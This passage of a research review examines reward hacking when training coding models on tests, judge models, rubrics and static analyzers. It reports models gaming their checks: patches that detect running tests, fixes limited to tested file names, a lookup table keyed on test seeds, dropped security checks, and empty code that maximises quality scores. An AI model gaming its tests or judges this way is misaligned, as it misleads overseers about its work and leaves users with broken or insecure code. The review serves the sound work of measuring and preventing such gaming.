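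These results don't rule out some harm from weak tests. The models trained on strong tests gained only about two points on the held-out problems, and the data are consistent with weak tests reducing that gain by 0.75 points, which is more than a third. On the 47 held-out MBPP problems whose own tests were weak, the first model did 1.6 points worse after training on weak tests, but the DeepSeek model did better. Zhang discloses that language models ran the analyses and drafted the paper, and that a human made each ruling in the audit.

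### A judge that the model learns to convince

A judge model can wrongly accept any incorrect answer that looks right, whereas a test suite has fixed cases and therefore the same few gaps each time. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training then made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. After two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

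Zhou deliberately kept the accuracy low by making the model reply in a format that left little room for reasoning, so that it would make plenty of mistakes. A judge can overrate only wrong answers, so the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy can't exceed the model's error rate. Here that limit was 79 points, and the gap reached 73.5. When the model could reason at length, its accuracy was about 84% before training, so the limit was about 16 points, and the gap was under 9.

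The new errors fooled other judges as well. A Gemma model accepted 92% of the wrong answers, up from 76%. When three judges from different families all had to agree, they still accepted 55%. When that panel was used as the reward, the model learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%. On average, the wrong answers were shorter than before and tidy in form, without padding or odd phrasing, but their arithmetic was wrong.

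When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer while checking it, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing the two reduced this to 1.2%. The judge could solve 93% of these problems alone, so it was capable of rejecting the errors but failed to do so when shown a plausible answer first. Rewarding only answers that matched the judge's independent solution kept false positives at zero throughout training.

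It didn't make the model better at mathematics, though, and even rewarding the true answers raised accuracy by only 3 points. The training was too brief to teach much under any reward, so the experiment shows how fast a judge's scores can diverge from actual correctness, but little about how much real ability a model would gain or lose in a longer run. The outcome also varied by chance. With a Gemma model in both roles, three of five runs showed the inflation.

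Zhou repeated the test on code without any training, using best-of-n on 120 recent programming problems. A Qwen3-1.7B model judged its own programs, and hidden tests showed which ones worked. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points. Picking the judge's favorite of 16 programs widened the gap to 59 points but raised the share of working programs only from 27% to 29%. A judge with 8 billion parameters cut the gap to 38 points, and having it write its own solution first cut the gap to 23. The same step made the small judge slightly worse because its own solutions were mostly wrong.

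### Checklists

Developers can make a judge's grading more specific by giving it a rubric, a list of points to check, and turning its verdicts into a score. They use rubrics where no test exists, and a reward for readable code would probably need one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubric scores to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. One version used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then checked the results against the same rubrics.

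The experiments measured the exploitation rate, which is the share of points the training judge had newly begun to credit that all three checkers rejected. With the weak judge, this rate rose over training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak judge's reward kept rising until the end of training, but the model trained with it peaked at step 200 on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

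As in Zhang's experiment, training mostly produced more of the kinds of error that were there from the start, but here the share of errors also grew. The judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, implied something it should have stated, or was on the right topic without making the right point.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside checker. They measured how likely the model was, without seeing the rubric, to write the answers it had written while seeing it. In all four main runs, this likelihood stopped improving within 100 steps of the peak in true quality. The impossibility proof by Moya and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because the measure also uses the text of the rubric, which contains some information about what makes an answer good.

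Even when the strong judge was used in training, judges that scored answers with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges that compared answers as a whole preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the rubric's points were for including something, so adding material raised the score. A code rubric that rewards error handling and comments without penalizing excess could likewise produce the clutter that programmers complain about.

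A model can also exploit the way a rubric adds up its points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that under the usual weighted average, a model can miss a critical requirement and recover the lost reward by meeting easy ones. In code, tidy variable names could make up for a security hole. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study such problems one at a time in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known biases in a rubric judge, much as Egashira and colleagues did with a verifier for sums. This lets them identify when the hacking begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead compares the training judge with a stronger one from another model family on unfamiliar questions, and warns that the stronger judge isn't ground truth either.

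### Why some faults are mild and others severe

Zhang's result probably differs from the more alarming ones mainly because of how widely each error applies. A gap in one MBPP test suite rewards particular wrong programs for one problem, and a model gains nothing from it elsewhere. "Certainly" and "python" worked on every problem, so every training step reinforced the same habit. A judge's tendency to overrate plausible answers is nearly as general. If so, the gaps to worry about in a code reward are those that many problems share, such as tests that never check what a program does with bad input.

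More training makes a reusable error worse, as the weak rubric judge shows, but it doesn't seem to turn scattered errors into a reusable one, at least in small models over 800 steps. Zhang saw no growth in that time, whereas Egashira's verifier for near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50.

The evidence on how model strength affects exploitation is mixed. Gao's larger language model did not overoptimize more than the smaller one. Models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters increased their exploitation of the weak rubric judge by about the same amount. Zhou's ceiling implies that a stronger model is safer on a given task because it makes fewer mistakes for a judge to accept. However, developers train stronger models on harder tasks, where they can again make such mistakes. None of these experiments tested whether a much more capable model would find loopholes that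 a small one misses, and Zhang explicitly leaves that question open.

Task length may be the most important difference for programming. An MBPP solution is one short function, and a few tests cover much of what it can do. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 larger jobs, from a parser for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but hidden tests combined the features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap between the two scores was larger for smaller models. Zhang cites the benchmark as a limit on the MBPP result and reports that the gap widens by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size.

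Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but part of it may come from agents that weren't aiming at the tests and failed because combining features is harder than building them one by one. SpecBench measures finished agents and trains none, so it can't show what a model would learn from such rewards. It does show that visible tests leave far more unchecked on long programs than on MBPP. Repeating Zhang's experiment on programs of that size, with weak tests in one set of runs and strong tests in the other, would show whether models learn to exploit what the weak tests miss.

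## How code quality is measured and how reliable the measures are

A change to a real software project has to do what it was meant to do, leave the rest of the program working and make sense to the next person who edits the code. Developers judge such changes with tests, static analyzers, judge models and human reviewers, and the resources each one requires limit where they can use it. Egashira and colleagues needed 128,000 verdicts for each of their training runs on simple arithmetic, more than a person could supply, though a program can.

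### Tests that accept bad code

In each SWE-bench task, an agent receives a copy of a public software project and an issue, which is a report of a fault or missing feature. The agent responds with a patch, a set of changes to the code. The project's developers resolved the same issue in the past, so there is a reference patch for comparison, and the agent's patch is checked with the tests from that time. The agent succeeds if the tests that failed on the old code now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a later and harder set of tasks, uses the same rule.

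Running a program's tests takes no human effort and no second model, but it detects only the faults that some test triggers. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a patch plausible if it passes its tests. To be correct, the patch must also behave as intended on all the inputs the program should handle.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how easily a wrong patch can pass a task's tests. An attacking model saw the issue, the tests and the start of the reference patch, and tried to write patches that would pass without solving the issue. Rajan tested these patches, then ran each one that passed and the reference patch on 6 to 12 inputs to compare their behavior. The audit covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had screened for fair tests. With Claude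 Sonnet 4 as the attacker, a patch that behaved differently from the reference passed the tests in 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%). With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests.

Gupta and Joshi quote 28.5% from an earlier version of this audit. Rajan's first figure excludes three tasks because a comparison to the reference patch showed that the attacker's only passing patches were the real fix. Counting those tasks would raise the figure to 28.6%.

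Some of the patches were obvious cheats. One checked whether particular test functions were running and changed its behavior if they were. Another applied its fix only to the exact file names in the test. But a patch that behaves differently from the reference isn't always wrong, since the issue may allow both behaviors. In 8.2% of tasks with the older attacker and 21.8% with the newer one, the difference appeared on an input that the issue itself described.

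Rajan also examined SWE-smith, a public collection of 5,016 agent runs that researchers had used to train a coding model. They had kept only runs whose patches passed the tests, as a self-training loop does. In a sample of 873 patches that didn't match the reference, 19.4% gave a different result from it on a case that the issue described. A model reviewed these and judged 60 of the 873, or 6.9%, to be wrong fixes. The share is 6.4% if only patches that a second model also called wrong are counted, and 10.5% if patches that either model called wrong are counted. No person checked the labels. One wrong patch recognized the tests by their random seeds and returned answers from a prepared table, and another dropped two security checks from a service that issues login tokens.

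The 6.9% is a share of the accepted patches, so it isn't the tests' false-positive rate.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that a higher share of passing patches from finished agents failed stronger tests. It strengthened the tests for about half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, to cover code that the old tests never reached and catch plausible mistakes that they would miss. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. Some of those rejections may be mistakes, since Zhang's audit of the tests added to MBPP found that about half of the rejections there were.

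Newer benchmarks have the same problem to varying degrees. *Veritas* (2026) reports that 6 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line work, accepted a deliberately corrupted output. DeepSWE did better in Rajan's audit. One attempt at cheating per task succeeded on 9 of its 112 tasks, and a model judged only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from its public leaderboard to be wrong.

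### Tests that reject good code

Developers usually write a test to confirm a particular change, so the test may require a function name or error message that isn't in the issue. A correct patch that uses a different one will fail. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. The rate among the other 362 tasks is probably lower, because a task looks harder when its tests reject correct code.

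OpenAI had encouraged developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated these under human supervision, and five experienced engineers separately reviewed each one. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some tests required details that the instructions didn't give, while others checked too little, so incomplete patches passed. Some instructions were incomplete or misleading. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

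In a training loop, a test that requires an unstated name rewards only the patches that happen to guess it. Making tests stricter catches more bad code but may also reject more good code. When Rajan had a model write new tests to block the cheating patches, 61.9% of the new tests also rejected the reference patch. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 hours of engineers' time repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks. Rajan then tried to cheat on 100 tasks from the repaired version and still got a cheating patch past the tests on 23.

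Even a carefully built check can reject good work or accept bad work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which describes a project in which agents rebuilt old software, lists 28 defects in the project's own checks. Of these, 24 made checks reject good work and 2 made them accept bad work. One check gave full marks for passing at least 90% of cases. It had 13 cases, so a design could fail one and still get full marks, and a circuit design with a proven fault passed.

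### Counting complexity, duplication and rule violations

Tests can't show which of two working programs is easier to maintain. Given any list of invoices, both of these Python functions return the total of the unpaid ones:

```python
def total_owed(invoices):
    return sum(i.amount for i in invoices if not i.paid)
```

```python
def total_owed(invoices):
    total = 0
    if invoices is None:
        return 0
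    if len(invoices) == 0:
        return 0
    for invoice in invoices:
        if invoice.paid == False:
            total = total + invoice.amount
    return total
```

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, counts the independent paths through a piece of code. An analyzer starts at 1 and adds 1 for each loop or condition. The first function has one of each and scores 3, while the second has a loop and three conditions and scores 5. Duplication is the share of lines that repeat code found elsewhere. If a programmer copied the second function and changed one line to add up the paid invoices, a duplication checker would flag most of both copies. Rule violations are places where the code matches one of a list of discouraged patterns. A rule might flag the comparison with False, or the check for an empty list, which is unnecessary because the loop would do nothing if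 the list were empty.

An analyzer can compute all three measures for every output in a training run without executing the code. But they don't measure whether the code works. Deleting "not" from the first function makes it add up the wrong invoices but leaves its complexity at 3. The measures also don't show whether the second function's extra complexity is useful. If the list is missing, the second function returns 0 and the first crashes, but whether that precaution is worth having depends on the rest of the program.

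*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) used such measures to study agents that keep extending their own code. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add two more languages, searches by code structure, automatic corrections and finally another three languages. At each checkpoint, the agent receives the new requirements and its own previous code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests. An agent that designed its first version only for Python therefore has to work around that decision or rewrite the program.

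The first of their two measures, structural erosion, is the extent to which complexity has piled up in a few functions. Each function has a mass,

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. The two invoice functions have masses of 4.2 and 15.8, and neither is complex enough to count as eroded. Now take a program with one function of complexity 12 and 36 lines, which has a mass of 72, and four functions of complexity 3 and 9 lines, each with a mass of 9. Its erosion is 72/108, or 0.67. Cutting the large function into two, with complexities of 6 and 7, would reduce erosion to zero, even if the cut came at an arbitrary point and made the program harder to follow.

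The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match at least one of 137 rules against wasteful code.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Erosion rose over the course of a problem in 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one run, the main function of a program by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints.

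Average verbosity was 0.19 in 473 public Python projects written by people, compared with 0.44 in the agents' code. Average erosion was 0.34 in the human projects and 0.68 in the agents' code. Erosion also rose less often in the human projects, increasing in 53% of them.

The comparison of verbosity levels probably overstates the difference, because the researchers based some of their rules on wasteful habits they had seen in agents' code. Those rules don't explain the rise in verbosity over a run, though, because duplication grew by 96% while the density of rule violations hardly changed. It is less clear how closely erosion reflects the quality of maintenance. The most popular projects, which include major frameworks, averaged 0.37 for erosion, slightly worse than the 0.33 of hobby projects.

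The researchers also told three models to avoid a list of cluttered and over-engineered patterns.

| Model | Instructions | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Avoid clutter | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | Avoid clutter | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
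| GPT-5.5 | Avoid clutter | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The instructions made the code cleaner from the start, but it generally still got worse at about the same rate. Only GPT-5.4 finished with cleaner code than it began with. GPT-5.5 passed 18 checkpoints with the instructions and 29 without them. The standard results come from each model's best run, so part of that drop may be due to chance. Telling the models to write a plan first had a smaller effect on clutter and also reduced the number of checkpoints they passed.

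These models could evidently write less cluttered code than they did by default, so a quality signal would have better outputs to select.

### Judge models

A judge model can detect problems that an analyzer can't count, such as a misleading name or a precaution that the rest of the program makes unnecessary. Each evaluation requires running a language model, which takes more compute than running an analyzer but is still practical during training.

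Judges are much less accurate than exact checks where researchers can compare the two. Gupta and Joshi report that on a standard set of mathematics problems, a judge model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of 0.50. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, for a J of 0.90. Rajan found that a judge was similarly lenient when deciding whether a new test would stop a particular cheating patch. Rajan could check 61 of its "yes" answers by running the test, and 30 of them were wrong.

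In one study in the review, combining nine leading judge models was worth only about two independent votes, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. A judge's accuracy can also fall as the model it grades improves. One judge, working without a reference answer, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

There is less evidence on how often judges agree with people about code. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers agreed with the AI agents' explanation of what was wrong with a task in 74% of cases. They differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. The agents may have overlooked missing tests, and a judge of code could likewise overlook a missing check. Agreement between models is a poor substitute for agreement with people, because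 models that share mistakes can agree and still be wrong. Rajan's first two reviewers agreed on 79% of the patches they both examined, but random labels in the same proportions would have agreed on about half.

Research on prose has established that learned graders favor long answers. A code judge with this bias would reward clutter. The experiments with judges described earlier gave conflicting results on length, and none graded code for readability. A developer could test a judge by adding useless lines to working programs and checking whether their grades go up.

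### What maintainers would accept

A software project's maintainers decide which changes go in, so their verdict is the closest to what developers want from a quality score. In March 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes). The pull requests came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests.

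The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. The AI patches were mixed with 47 human-written ones that the projects had merged into their code years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human patches. METR treated this as the highest rate a model could be expected to reach, and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

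Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted score averaged 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, and without the adjustment the difference was 35 points. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others, they said, broke other code or failed to solve the issue, so the tests had missed faults in behavior as well as readability.

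The size of the gap is uncertain. With only 47 human patches, their 68% acceptance rate could be off by about 13 points either way, and METR's error margins don't include this. At the ends of that range, the model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted score of 42% or 62%. The maintainers also reviewed patches for old issues without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognized some of the human patches.

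METR cautions that the result doesn't show a basic limit on what the models can do. Each model had a single attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after feedback, and better instructions might fix many of the faults. The models are also no longer current. METR says Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which counts against the claim that models get steadily worse at writing clean code as they get better at writing code that works. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

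The maintainers also reviewed 31 AI patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This may be consistent with OpenAI's finding that the tests for most of the tasks it audited reject correct code, because the two checks differed. OpenAI chose hard tasks and looked for any correct solution that the tests would reject, while METR checked only whether the tests had wrongly rejected these particular patches.

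### A maintainer's standards as a rubric

Maintainers can't review every output of a training run, but they can write down what they would look for. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built this way at Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers created 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and wrote a rubric for each one based on their standards.

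Some items in the rubric are blockers, requirements that a patch must meet or the maintainer would refuse it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it earns points for the items it satisfies, weighted by importance. A patch therefore cannot make up for a failed blocker by doing well on other items, as it could under a plain weighted average.

Exact checks, such as tests of behavior and limits on which files a patch may change, cover as much of the rubric as possible. Tests that the agent wrote must fail on the old code, since a test that passes there would not have detected the fault. A judge model grades readability and style against the maintainer's written instructions. Another model adapts the tests to the names the agent chose. This makes them less likely to reject a good patch over naming, but the results of otherwise exact tests then depend on a model.

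One task is to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. For a warning of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same message either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this flaw a blocker.

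To check a rubric, its author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid but unusual solution to see whether it fails. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to confirm that the scores separate them. Lu and colleagues claim that the process works well, but they describe the result inconsistently. In one place they report an 81% lower rate of false positives than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another they report 81% fewer false positives and false negatives than other leading benchmarks. Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them, so outsiders can't easily check either claim. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an independent summary of an earlier version, relies on Cognition's own results.

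Cognition published the latest version, *FrontierCode 2.0*, in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. These are average rubric scores, not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. For example, a model would score 45% if 60% of its patches passed every blocker and those patches earned three quarters of the points on average.

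A rubric like this takes a lot of work to write but can then be applied thousands of times with little effort. However, a training loop that used it would optimize against a fixed list and a judge model, with the weaknesses that the rubric experiments found. A blind review like METR's could serve as the independent measure.

### When reviewers disagree

The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. Most of the disagreement seems to have been over small remaining fixes, since they rated about 85% of these patches as at least 80% of the way to being ready. METR gave each patch to only one maintainer, so the study doesn't show how often two maintainers would agree on the same patch.

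Why maintainers disagree matters more for training than how much they disagree. Suppose every maintainer has a 68% chance of accepting any acceptable patch, regardless of its style. Two maintainers would agree on such a patch only 56% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²), but the average of many verdicts would still be a dependable score. A model trained on single verdicts would learn more slowly but in the right direction, as it does with other random errors. If each maintainer instead applies a consistent standard that differs from the others', averaging produces a compromise that may suit no project. A mistake that all the reviewers share would be worse, because their agreement would make the score look reliable.

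When standards differ, FrontierCode lets a project's maintainer decide. This makes the score more repeatable, but the score then measures only that maintainer's written standard, which can differ from what the project accepts in practice. In 80% of version 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found faults in the merged code. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping uncertain verdicts as a separate category, which would at least prevent close calls from being reported as fact.

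A quality score could also be validated by showing that it predicts outcomes that don't depend on reviewers' agreement, such as how long the next change takes or how many faults it introduces. SlopCodeBench comes close to testing this because every checkpoint builds on the agent's earlier code. The average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold from the start of a problem to the end, and erosion and verbosity rose too. But the programs also grew, so it is unclear how much of the extra cost came from poor structure and how much from size.

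## Experiments that optimize a code-quality score

Several research groups have trained models on quality scores from static analyzers and judge models before anyone had validated those scores. Their experiments are the most direct test of whether optimizing such a score improves the code or only the score.

### Tests plus an analyzer

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, introduced REAL, a reinforcement-learning method with a two-part reward:

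reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × function

Quality is 1 if a static analyzer finds no fault in the program and 0 if it finds any. Function is the share of the problem's tests that the program passes. A program that crashes or has invalid syntax gets −1 instead. The researchers average the two parts, so α is 0.5.

They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on two sets of security tasks and one set of algorithmic problems. On the algorithmic problems, "quality" meant maintainability, which they measured with MyPy, a tool that checks Python code for missing or inconsistent type declarations. A type declaration states, for example, that a function takes text and returns a number. This is a narrow part of what programmers mean by maintainable code. The table gives results on 519 test problems for the smallest and largest models.

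| Model size | Reward during training | Passes all tests | No faults found | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | None (original model) | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 billion | Tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 billion | Analyzer only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 billion | Both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7 billion | None (original model) | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| 7 billion | Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
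| 7 billion | Analyzer only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| 7 billion | Both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Training with the combined reward raised the share of problems on which the larger model passed both checks from 10.8% to 62.0%, and the model solved as many problems as the one trained on tests alone. Asking the original model for maintainable code raised the share only to 16.0%. Training it to imitate maintainable reference solutions raised the share to 46.6%.

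Rewarding a model only for passing tests can make its code much less secure. In one set of tasks, the model had to write database queries that use a visitor's input. If a program pastes that input straight into the query, an attacker can type in database commands, which is called SQL injection. Before training, 75 of the 7-billion-parameter model's 85 programs passed the security analyzer. After training with a reward based only on tests, 5 did, although the share that passed the tests rose from 65% to 87%. With the combined reward, all 85 passed the analyzer and 86% passed the tests.

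This supports the programmers' complaint that training a model to write working code can make its code worse in ways that tests don't measure. But this doesn't always happen, since training on tests alone hardly changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model's code passed the type check.

The main weakness of the study is that the same analyzer gave the reward and graded the results. The scores would look the same if a model had learned to pass the analyzer's checks without writing safer code. Yao and colleagues built their security analyzer to report too many faults rather than too few, which makes it harder for unsafe code to pass. But it uses rules of thumb to recognize when a program has made the input safe, and a model could learn to trigger those rules without making the input safe.

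### Why a fault count rewards doing nothing

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving the quality of model-written code, lists several cases of models gaming a quality score. The most extreme comes from the REAL paper. Yao and colleagues report that when they rewarded quality alone in early experiments on a set of security tasks, the model learned to produce "trivial outputs", such as empty code or comments, that earned the highest quality scores. They give no figures and mention the result only to explain why they added tests.

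The result occurs because an analyzer counts faults only in the code that is there, so a line can add faults to the total but never subtract any. A program with no lines therefore always gets the lowest possible total, zero. Dividing by the program's length doesn't help, because a single harmless line also has zero faults per line. If the whole body of the earlier function that adds up unpaid invoices were "return 0", it would have the lowest possible cyclomatic complexity, no duplication and no type errors. Only a test with an unpaid invoice would show that it doesn't work.

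A reward for quality alone doesn't always lead to empty code. In the table, it cut the smallest model's success rate on the tests from 19.7% to 4.4%, but the largest model's only from 59.0% to 56.5%. On one set of security tasks, the largest model passed slightly more tests than before. This may be because a capable model can add missing type declarations to a program that already works, while it is easier for a weak model to write less. In the arithmetic experiment with planted trigger words, the damage also depended on what else the model did when it produced the rewarded feature.

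Gaming can also be harder to notice than an empty file, as when a program drops an important check that the analyzer's rules don't cover. In one study that Kadam cites, researchers had a model revise code repeatedly and kept only the revisions that passed a static analyzer. Hidden security weaknesses were more common with this filter than without it (20.8% versus 12.5%), because the analyzer's rules didn't detect the removal of protective code. In another study, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed a security analyzer.

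### Ten techniques at the same budget

Most of the studies in Kadam's review couldn't have detected such side effects, because only 70 of the 628 measured any aspect of quality other than the one they targeted. The review counts 737 separate results, of which 561 report an improvement in the targeted quality. Of these, 257 also report better correctness, 143 report unchanged, mixed or worse correctness, and 161 don't report correctness.

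A second problem is that a method which calls a model several times to write, criticize and revise a program may look better than a single attempt only because it uses more calls. Kadam therefore reran ten techniques with equal numbers of model calls, using Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Google's Gemma 4.

The baseline was best-of-n with a quality score. The model writes n programs, a filter removes those that fail the problem's example tests, and three static analyzers rank the rest by a weighted count of their faults. The analyzer loop instead shows the model up to three faults at a time from the same analyzers, asks for a revision, and keeps the revision if it still passes the example tests and has fewer faults.

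Kadam also fine-tuned the two Gemma models in three ways. The first trained them to imitate clean solutions that pass the tests. The second trained them on pairs of working solutions to prefer the one with fewer faults. The third used reinforcement learning and followed REAL in rewarding code for passing tests and having no faults, but it used GRPO.

The table shows maintainability faults per 1,000 lines and the average grade from a judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, on a scale from 1 to 5. Kadam corrected for the judge's preference for long code. Every method except the single attempt had a budget of four calls, and the reinforcement-learning column shows a trained model that also used best-of-four.

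| Model | Measure | One attempt | Best-of-four | Analyzer loop | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Faults | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Judge's grade | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | Faults | 29.2 | 21.8 | 11.3 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | Judge's grade | 3.55 | 3.92 | 3.75 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | Faults | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Judge's grade | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 | 4.51 |
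| Gemma 4 26B | Faults | 28.9 | 20.7 | 10.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Judge's grade | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.84 | 4.44 |

The analyzer loop left about half as many faults as best-of-four, but the judge, whose grades didn't involve the analyzers, rated its code lower on all four models. A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, did the same on three of them. The first judge still preferred the loop's code to a single attempt on three models.

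Fine-tuning had a similar but milder effect. Reinforcement learning removed about a third of the faults that remained with best-of-four. The judge's grade was nearly the same for the larger Gemma model and slightly higher for the smaller one. Security tests, which require programs to both work and resist attack, showed no clear difference from best-of-four.

None of the other techniques Kadam tried consistently beat best-of-four on complexity, the judges' grades or the security tests. These were asking for quality, planning before coding, having the model criticize its own work, adding a second model as reviewer, and supplying style guides and examples of secure code. With a single call, asking for quality raised the number of faults on all four models, by 4 to 7 per 1,000 lines. In SlopCodeBench, instructions reduced clutter, but they listed particular patterns to avoid, whereas Kadam's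 gave only the general aim.

### What the comparison says about quality scores

Best-of-n does badly by comparison only if its ranking score is useless, so its success partly supports the view that a quality signal is enough. Choosing among four programs by their faults raised the judge's grade by 0.31 to 0.74 points, although the judge played no part in the choice. On the three open models, it also raised by about 7 percentage points the share of server programs that both worked and resisted attack. Some of this gain may come from the filter for example tests rather than the ranking.

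Kadam rated 440 of the programs for readability and maintainability. The ratings had a correlation of −0.81 with the fault count, where −1 would mean that programs with more faults always got lower ratings. The analyzer loop cut the faults to half the level of best-of-four, but the human ratings didn't improve. They were 0.14 points lower, within the margin of error of 0.26. A score can therefore agree well with human judgment over a broad sample of programs but lose much of its value once a process optimizes it directly. Part of the correlation may come from differences between the four models, since a strong model tends to do better on both measures.

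Even best-of-n showed signs of overoptimization, as it does with learned reward models. As n grew to 16, the chosen programs had fewer faults, but with both Gemma models, a falling share of them passed the hidden tests of HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems. The chosen programs had passed only the few example tests, so some were wrong, and the ranking did not penalize wrong programs.

Other results on correctness are harder to interpret. The analyzer loop lowered the pass rate on HumanEval+ by 5 to 10 points on three of the four models compared with a single attempt. Fine-tuning lowered it by 8 to 11 points on the larger Gemma but not on the smaller one. None of these losses appeared on problems from programming contests held after the models' training data ended, but those results are less precise, and Kadam notes that losses of up to about six points could have gone undetected.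 The models may have partly memorized HumanEval+, so that any change to their usual answers lowers their scores. Alternatively, two of them already scored about 96% on it, so changes were more likely to lower their scores than raise them.

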